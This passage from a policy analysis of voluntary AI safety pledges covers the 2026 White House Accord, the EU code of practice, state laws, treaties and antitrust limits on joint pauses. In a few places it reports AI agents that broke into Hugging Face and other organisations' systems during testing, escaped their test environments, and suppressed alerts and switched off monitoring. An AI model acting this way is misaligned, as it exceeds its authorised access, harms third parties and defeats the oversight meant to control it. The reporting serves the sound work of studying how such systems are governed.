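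A lot depends on terms the companies have yet to settle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that depends on it for future work, and agree with that auditor on what to examine. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings. In the terms used for industry codes, the audits may raise the chance of detection, *p*, but add little to the loss, *L*, because customers and regulators may never hear about a breach. The committee's independence will also vary. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

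### Morally binding

The Accord creates no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this with his June 2026 order, which had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The firm writes that the White House then "apparently went in the other direction".

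A company that broke the Accord might still face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company would be taking a risk if it publicly claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none. The FTC's chairman also heads the government's new AI task force with the director of national intelligence, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. But the FTC would have to show that a specific claim had misled people in a way that mattered to them. That would be much easier with a false statement about a named auditor than with a promise of "robust" controls, which is probably too vague.

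The signatories wrote that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also said they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. The sentence on codification doesn't oblige anyone to propose or support a law, and it sets no date or condition for revisiting the idea. But it makes it harder for the six companies to argue later that audits are unworkable or that a law requiring them would be unreasonable. Opponents of a law can also cite the Accord to argue that Congress should wait to see how well it works.

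### Dates for the auditors

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) points out that the companies signed in September without setting firm deadlines. Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the task force met the companies' representatives. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reported an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The White House confirmed it the same day in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which said each company is to have its own safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

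| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the board committees. The White House said that the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only that they "will aim" to have the committees meet. The second item in the table is also easier to fulfil than some headlines implied. According to Sputnik's longer quotation from the statement, by 31 December the companies only have to announce when they will introduce the technical controls.

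So the auditors are to be in place a month before the standards they might apply, and possibly well before the controls they are supposed to check. This order may be reasonable, because auditors who arrive early can help write a standard that outsiders can test. The chemical industry's auditors never had such a standard for emissions and checked mainly for procedures. But auditors who help design the controls may later be reluctant to criticise them.

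Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that no date has been announced for completing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. He also reports that the companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, rather than one by one. That could help them agree on common standards, but may make it harder for officials to see which company is holding the others back.

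The government's task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to do its work. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks in three areas. One is "model control and accountability", the subject of the Accord. The 120 days end in February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' second deadline. By then officials should know whether all six companies have hired an auditor, but they are unlikely to have many audit results to help them decide whether the promises should become law.

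## AI codes tied to governments and laws, from 2023

In October 2023, three months after the first White House pledge, the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers. In 2025, the European Union published a code that helps companies comply with a binding law. California, New York and Illinois have since made some of the industry's voluntary promises compulsory. Governments have also agreed on one AI treaty and started a series of talks at the United Nations.

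### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 code is named after Hiroshima, where the group's leaders met in May 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These organisations should look for risks before releasing a system, watch for misuse afterwards, publish the system's capabilities and limits, protect it from theft and label what it generates. Much of this repeats what AI companies had promised the White House in July.

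At first nobody checked who was following the code. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire on seven subjects. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists these as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. The OECD publishes each company's answers in full under the company's name and encourages yearly updates.

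By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. The 44 include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not reported.

In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis. About 20 of the organisations had published a report by the end of November. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not.

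The only analysis so far, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers the first 20 reports. A summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes large differences between companies. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards, and large technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating risks to society. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts. Most companies told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical labels such as watermarks.

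These findings are based on what companies reported about themselves. The OECD does not review or verify the reports, so a company could describe a test it never ran without the OECD checking. The OECD also warns that appearing on its list does not certify compliance with the code. The reports are hard to compare because a frontier developer and a small firm adapting someone else's model may answer the same question about very different systems.

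Participants strongly opposed ranking the public Hiroshima reports, arguing that this would punish honest companies and discourage others from taking part. No one grades the reports, even privately. American nuclear operators make a similar argument for keeping their safety ratings secret, but their chief executives see one another's ratings.

Several participants said that completing the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, but it is the companies' own account. Companies still report against the code, but there is little other evidence of its effect.

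### What a company gains by signing the EU code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Under article 53, they must document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models, which are classed as posing "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice.

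Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, using more than 1,600 written submissions and comments from 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

A company does not have to sign, but European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what changes if it does:

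1. A senior executive signs a form, and the Commission adds the company to a public list.
2. The company can then show that it complies with articles 53 and 55 by following the code. If it opts out of a chapter, it loses this advantage for the duties in that chapter.
3. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, concentrates on whether the company follows the code.
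4. A company that does not sign must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that satisfies the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.
5. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and has to invite companies to sign any new version.

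A company's legal duties are the same whether or not it signs the code. Signing mainly saves it paperwork and makes the Commission's decisions more predictable. Codex food standards give governments a similar advantage in trade disputes.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It had complained that the copyright rules went too far.

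Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat in *AI Act*. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The code does contain many specific steps that are not in the law. But a company that finds a step excessive can leave that chapter unsigned and defend its own method, as xAI did. Meta remains bound by the Act itself.

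Lawyers have started to interpret the code much as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. The commitment divides responsibility into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The White House Accord's board committee and internal team would do some of the same jobs, but the EU code gives more detail on the resources people need to do them, including staff, money, information and computing power.

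### The Commission starts to ask questions

The AI Office could not punish anybody for breaking the rules on general-purpose models in their first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU had just postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, but it did not postpone these powers.

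Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance.

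Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the AI Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models. The Act requires developers to evaluate such models, but the duty to use independent evaluators comes from the code, which allows exceptions. If officials treat the code's standard as what the law normally requires, companies that never signed the code will find it harder to defend a lower one.

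The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents with AI agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* recounts Anthropic's report that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner's misconfigured environment gave it real internet access. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, a request that dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. On 6 November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in Europe and what the companies had changed since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

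Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This lack of knowledge is the harder problem, because even a large fine cannot make a company report something it has not noticed.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

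A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act applies to the agents' escapes, which happened during tests. Lawyers already dispute this, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks that arise from developing them. The exemption would be harder to invoke if a model was already on sale when it was tested.

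The code may help the Commission here because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and its safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. They could still argue that the Act does not cover these tests, but they would be disputing a duty they had publicly accepted. They could also withdraw their signatures, though doing so during an investigation would look bad and prompt more questions.

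The Commission's ability to check what companies tell it is still limited. Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By September the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three campaign and research groups complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to verify claims about test results and computing power. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for strict regulation, but Virkkunen's remarks about the press support the complaint.

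If the Commission opens a case, it must follow a fixed procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers the choice of independent experts, a company's right to see the file and its right to answer preliminary findings before a fine. None of the companies' earlier pledges included such a procedure. It gives the accused company a fair hearing, but it could also make a decision take a long time.

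### How the safety framework became a legal duty

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Officials and legislators soon took up the idea, showing how a pledge can turn into law.

| Text | What a developer does about its framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publishes it | None stated |
| EU code, 2025 | Keeps it up to date and gives the AI Office access to it | None for leaving the code, but a fine of 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million for breaking the AI Act |
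| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishes it, follows it, reviews it every year and explains important changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publishes it and follows it, on terms close to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill that would have made developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. Under SB 53, companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24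 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who warn of such dangers.

Under the law, California's attorney general can now sue a company that fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

But California lets companies set their own thresholds. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to write looser ones, much as fear of lawsuits made some Canadian chemical companies hesitate over Responsible Care.

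The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's 3 per cent rule, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and could force the company to hand over internal documents, which may worry it more than the fine.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with higher penalties. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, partly so that companies would not face two different sets of rules. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and assigned supervision to a new office in its financial regulator.

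California's legislators considered requiring outside audits but removed the requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois's SB 315 does require audits, which turns one of the White House Accord's promises into a legal duty. As with the Accord, much will depend on what the auditors examine.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies should not have to deal with fifty sets of rules. Congress could also replace the state laws with a national one, which might be weaker. But because the largest developers have been publishing frameworks for years, legislators would be arguing about how strict a duty should be rather than whether companies can perform it.

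### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe. All G7 members, including the United States, have signed.

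The EU was the first to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In July the EU was still the only one to have ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, before it enters into force. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three member states and one other signatory would also have to ratify it.

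Ratifying the convention would not by itself put strict duties on AI developers. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". When Ukraine signed, it declared that it would do the latter. The negotiators had to accommodate governments with very different views on regulating business, and this choice probably made it easier for the United States and Japan to sign. The convention also excludes national security, and no court enforces its rules.

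In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the convention is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. The EU code is voluntary but describes a developer's work in detail. So a government that ratifies the convention may ask less of a frontier developer than the Commission asks of a company that has signed the code. The convention could still matter in countries with no AI law, where ratification would oblige the government to adopt some rules.

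### The Geneva Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, United Nations members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and write a yearly report, which is not allowed to recommend particular policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The discussion, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all governments and to companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

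The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation" and share good practice. The Dialogue has no power to negotiate a treaty. Before its first meeting, one of its two chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, spoke of producing tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

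The participants met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. The scientific panel presented its annual report on the first morning. Governments then discussed topics including poorer countries' lack of computing power and skills, human rights, the protection of children and ways to cooperate.

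They produced a summary in which the two chairs described the debate and the points on which views seemed to be converging. They did not adopt a code, a declaration or any duty for AI developers. Such a summary commits governments to even less than a resolution taking note of a text, because delegates do not vote on it. The chairman's summary of the 2015 talks on a space code led to no negotiations.

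Governments left the harder choices for later. A second Dialogue is to take place in New York in 2027. Its chairs are then to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Nobody has yet proposed a draft treaty, so this differs from the deferral of the articles on State responsibility.

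Adopting rules was not the Geneva meeting's job, so it would be too harsh to call it a failure for adopting none. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see it as a rare opportunity at a time when other forums for cooperation are shrinking. Many participating countries have no seat in the G7 and no large AI developer to regulate. An AI agreement that grew out of the Dialogue might avoid the complaints of exclusion made against the EU's space code.

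Wide participation does not help much if the United States and China, which have the leading developers, disagree. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* places the Dialogue among several meetings in 2026 that showed the two countries moving further apart. Because the Dialogue was open to all countries, it also had to cover many subjects in two days, and the danger from the most capable models was only one of them.

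In November the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders. The open letter calls on the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI. Congress cannot negotiate a treaty for the president, but it could pass national rules that later give American negotiators something to offer.

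## How far the older codes are a guide to AI developers

Governments wrote most of the older codes for other governments, but the AI pledges come from companies. Companies answer to different courts, do much of their work in private and compete for customers. AI developers also replace their products much faster than makers of pesticides or infant formula do.

| Condition | Older case | AI developers | Is the older case a good guide? |
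|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can apply the text | Judges cite the unadopted articles on State responsibility as custom | Judges can use a pledge only through some other law | No |
| Outsiders can see a breach | Radar detects a missile, and anyone can photograph a formula label | Training and internal use happen inside the company | Only for documents that companies promise to publish |
| The text keeps its value during a delay | The rules on compensation have changed little since 1928 | The leading model changes about every seven weeks | For general duties, but not for technical limits |
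| Competitors can afford to comply | Nuclear operators inspect one another without losing business | A developer that pauses may lose its lead, and a joint pause may be illegal | For shared safety standards, but not for a slowdown |

### Enforcing a company's promise

Only states create customary international law, so companies can't make a pledge binding by keeping it. If every leading developer tested its models for ten years, none of them would have a duty under international law to continue.

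The law of negligence is the closest domestic equivalent. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what the rest of its industry does, as lawyers for Canadian chemical companies feared. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, published by BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes, also notes that courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards. But a judge considers the standard only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

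Contract law is less useful, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and the companies that signed commitments at the White House and in Seoul received no payment or service in return. But a large customer could write a safety promise into its own contract, much as the US State Department made its security companies join their industry's association.

Courts have heard claims about other promises by developers. In November 2026 a federal judge let subscribers sue Anthropic for breach of contract and deceptive advertising, but their complaint was about how much use of Claude they had paid for, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose as a non-profit. The judge dismissed his claims in May because he had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury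 rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), so the court did not decide whether a founding promise can bind a developer.

Consumer protection law comes closest to enforcing a pledge. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* argues that the FTC could enforce the 2023 White House commitments, because the agency judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over vaguely worded privacy policies on this basis. Most ended in settlements, so they are weaker precedents than the same number of court rulings would be.

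California is now making a similar argument under its own law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replies, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

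No court has tested these allegations. If California wins on this point, a developer could be liable for a misleading assurance about its internal testing even if no contract required the testing. Texas has also sued OpenAI over safety claims, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, but that case concerns its public chatbot.

Like California's penalties for breaking a safety framework, laws against deception may lead companies to promise less. Companies may also say less about the dangers. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued five developers to block their work on AI models, citing executives' own warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

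Investors can sue under securities law if a company misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count of 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. The investors mostly complained of exaggerated claims about AI products, hidden costs or inflated share prices. None of the main types of case the article describes involves a broken safety pledge. Investors could sue over one, but they would have to show that the pledge affected the share price, and nobody else could sue on the same basis.

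### What outsiders can see

Russian radar crews spotted the Norwegian research rocket in 1995 although nobody had warned them. A training run is much harder to observe. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power use with the help of satellite photographs, but they can't tell from the photographs which model the company is training or whether anyone tested it first. If a company uses a new model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists.

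The evidence needed to check a promise depends on what was promised. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. Inspectors checking a limit on the size of training runs would need to know how many chips a company has and how it uses them. A promise to test a model before using it internally is harder still to check, because inspectors would need test records and access to staff.

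Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools for verifying such agreements were not yet feasible. They argue that physical inspections of data centres could often replace these tools, and that the same methods could help a government regulate companies at home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. Some layers rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and others on people, such as whistleblowers.

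Both reports were written mainly with agreements between states in mind. A government can order a company to admit inspectors, but rival governments would have to agree to admit each other's inspectors, as they have sometimes done under nuclear arms treaties. Neither report shows that a complete system works in practice.

Nuclear peer review is a better model than the missile code for checking how a company behaves internally. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says Amodei's proposal would give outside evaluators continuing access to internal systems, training and safety practices, much like an employee's. They could notice a skipped safety test, which a count of chips would miss. They would also see trade secrets, so companies will want to control who the evaluators are and what they may publish.

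An AI developer may not know what its own systems have done, a problem that the older codes hardly had. A government knows when it has launched a missile. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The chance of detection, *p*, may therefore be low even at an honest company, and an auditor who relies on the company's own logs could miss the same incidents.

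### What a delay costs

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI says that no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

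The General Assembly discusses State responsibility every three years, or about 156 weeks:

156 ÷ 7 ≈ 22

If AI governance worked to the same timetable, the leading model would change about 22 times between one decision and the next. At the same rate, it would change about 15 times within the EU's two-year limit for reviewing its code, and about two and a half times in the four months between the signing of the White House Accord and the last of its first deadlines.

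The 22 changes of leader were not necessarily large gains in capability, and they don't measure how much more dangerous the models have become. The lead can change when one model scores slightly higher than another, and the gap may be smaller than the margin of error Epoch AI publishes. The count is also by model, so it can include a company's new release overtaking its own earlier one. The pace of these changes may not last.

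The calculation does show that drafters should avoid rules tied to a particular model or test score. The threshold in the July 2023 White House pledge, for example, was soon out of date. A duty to hire an independent auditor or report a serious incident doesn't become outdated in this way. The main rules of the 1981 infant formula code are still useful after 45 years.

Delaying a treaty can also improve its text. An AI treaty written in 2023 might well have left out agents that escape their test environments. But while governments put off a treaty on State responsibility, courts kept using the existing articles. For AI, the European Commission and a few American states can do some of what those courts did, but elsewhere companies largely decide for themselves.

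### Agreements between competitors

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which should make it easier for them to agree and to watch one another. They already cooperate when it suits them all. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to catch Chinese competitors that were copying their models' abilities, a practice none of them gains from allowing.

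A slowdown brings back the free-rider problem. The median stay at the top is seven weeks, so a company that stopped alone for two months would probably fall behind. Developers outside the agreement could also catch up with those inside it. Anthropic has therefore said that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

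Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why American law is an obstacle to such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like a limit on output.

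The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause, and others should pause work on similar models until they understand the danger. Felstead considers three versions of this proposal.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
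| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one developer's failure still cuts another's output |
| The developers sign a formal agreement with each other | High, and a court may find it illegal per se |

Rules on notifying competitors, verifying a pause and punishing defectors would make the pause more likely to work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but for a company to join one, its lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

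That litigation began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI), claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's remark that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent.

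The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed several weeks of talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a slowdown. Even a weak suit may make executives more careful about what they propose in public.

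Few antitrust specialists want to solve the problem with a broad exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both men. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

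In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

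The available protections mostly cover sharing information. A 2014 policy statement told companies that they could generally exchange technical data about cyber threats, but it did not address the pace of development. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff were seeking a narrow exemption for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. That exemption would not protect a pause either. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a federal law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

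Uncertainty about antitrust law may already limit joint safety work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released to the public. A comment by the International Center for Law & Economics to a federal inquiry cites a suggestion that antitrust worries may discourage similar work on unreleased models. Concerns about security and trade secrets could also explain why the companies left those models out.

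AI developers have different incentives from nuclear operators. A nuclear plant with fewer unplanned shutdowns sells more electricity, so its owner gains from improving safety. Developers could still copy the nuclear operators' peer reviews without much antitrust risk if they kept prices and release plans out of them. An agreement to release fewer models, or release them later, has no close precedent among the industry codes.

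### The argument over soft law for AI

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant has defended soft law for AI since before the current pledges. In a 2019 article he argued that legislatures cannot keep up with the technology, while companies and professional bodies can write non-binding rules quickly, revise them easily and apply them across borders. He accepted that the rules would be hard to enforce and suggested that insurers, research funders and the US Federal Trade Commission could provide some of the pressure to comply.

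Ben Wagner argued in 2018 that companies were offering ethical frameworks to escape regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the EU's expert group on AI, said that companies were using the debate about ethics to delay laws. He also said the group had dropped its absolute prohibitions, or "red lines", under pressure from industry. Brent Mittelstadt questioned whether principles could work at all in AI, which lacks medicine's long professional tradition and legal accountability.

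Defenders of voluntary codes answer that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all, and that a voluntary practice can lead to a law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites aviation, where airlines adopted voluntary standards that regulators later made compulsory. The example gives weaker support than it seems to, because airlines developed many of their standards when a regulator was already in place. Congress began regulating pilots and aircraft in 1926, when commercial air travel in the United States was still new.

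The two sides are closer on what a good voluntary code needs. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant later examined 634 soft law programmes for AI, found no mention of a means of enforcement in most of them, and treated this as a fault to correct. Wagner did not reject voluntary frameworks altogether, but wanted them to have outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of how they relate to the law. Critics can still object that companies have little reason to accept such conditions until a government threatens to impose them.

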